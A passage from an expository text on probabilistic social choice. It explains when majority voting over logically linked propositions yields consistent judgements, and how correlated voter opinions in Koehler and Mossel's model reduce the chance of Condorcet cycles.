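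A distribution can also make majority voting reliable without excluding any evaluation. Suppose each judge accepts each premise with probability 0.9, independently of the other premise and the other judges. About 81% of judges accept both, so a large court almost always accepts all three propositions. This is consistent with the theorem, because majority voting is nearly constant under this distribution. But it is still a much better rule than one that ignores the judges, because it would respond if their opinions changed. If the probability is 0.6 instead, only about 36% accept both premises, and a large court's majority judgements are almost always inconsistent.

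Real voters also do not form their opinions independently. Koehler and Mossel study a model of three alternatives in which profiles with more disagreement between voters are less likely. The parameter β measures how strongly voters tend to agree, and β = 0 means that they vote independently. In a large group, the probability that majority voting produces a cycle falls from 8.8% at β = 0 to about 3.9% at β = 1/2, and to zero as β approaches 3/4.

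Below 3/4, the impossibility theorem still holds, with a δ that depends on β but not on the number of voters. Above 3/4, majority voting is neither close to a dictatorship nor biased towards any alternative, yet the probability that it produces a cycle shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows.

Agreement has this effect only if it extends across society. In a second model, each voter tends to agree with just one partner, and the impossibility theorem holds however strong that tendency is. Real electorates sometimes produce cycles. Koehler and Mossel mention one in Danish voters' preferences among three candidates for prime minister.
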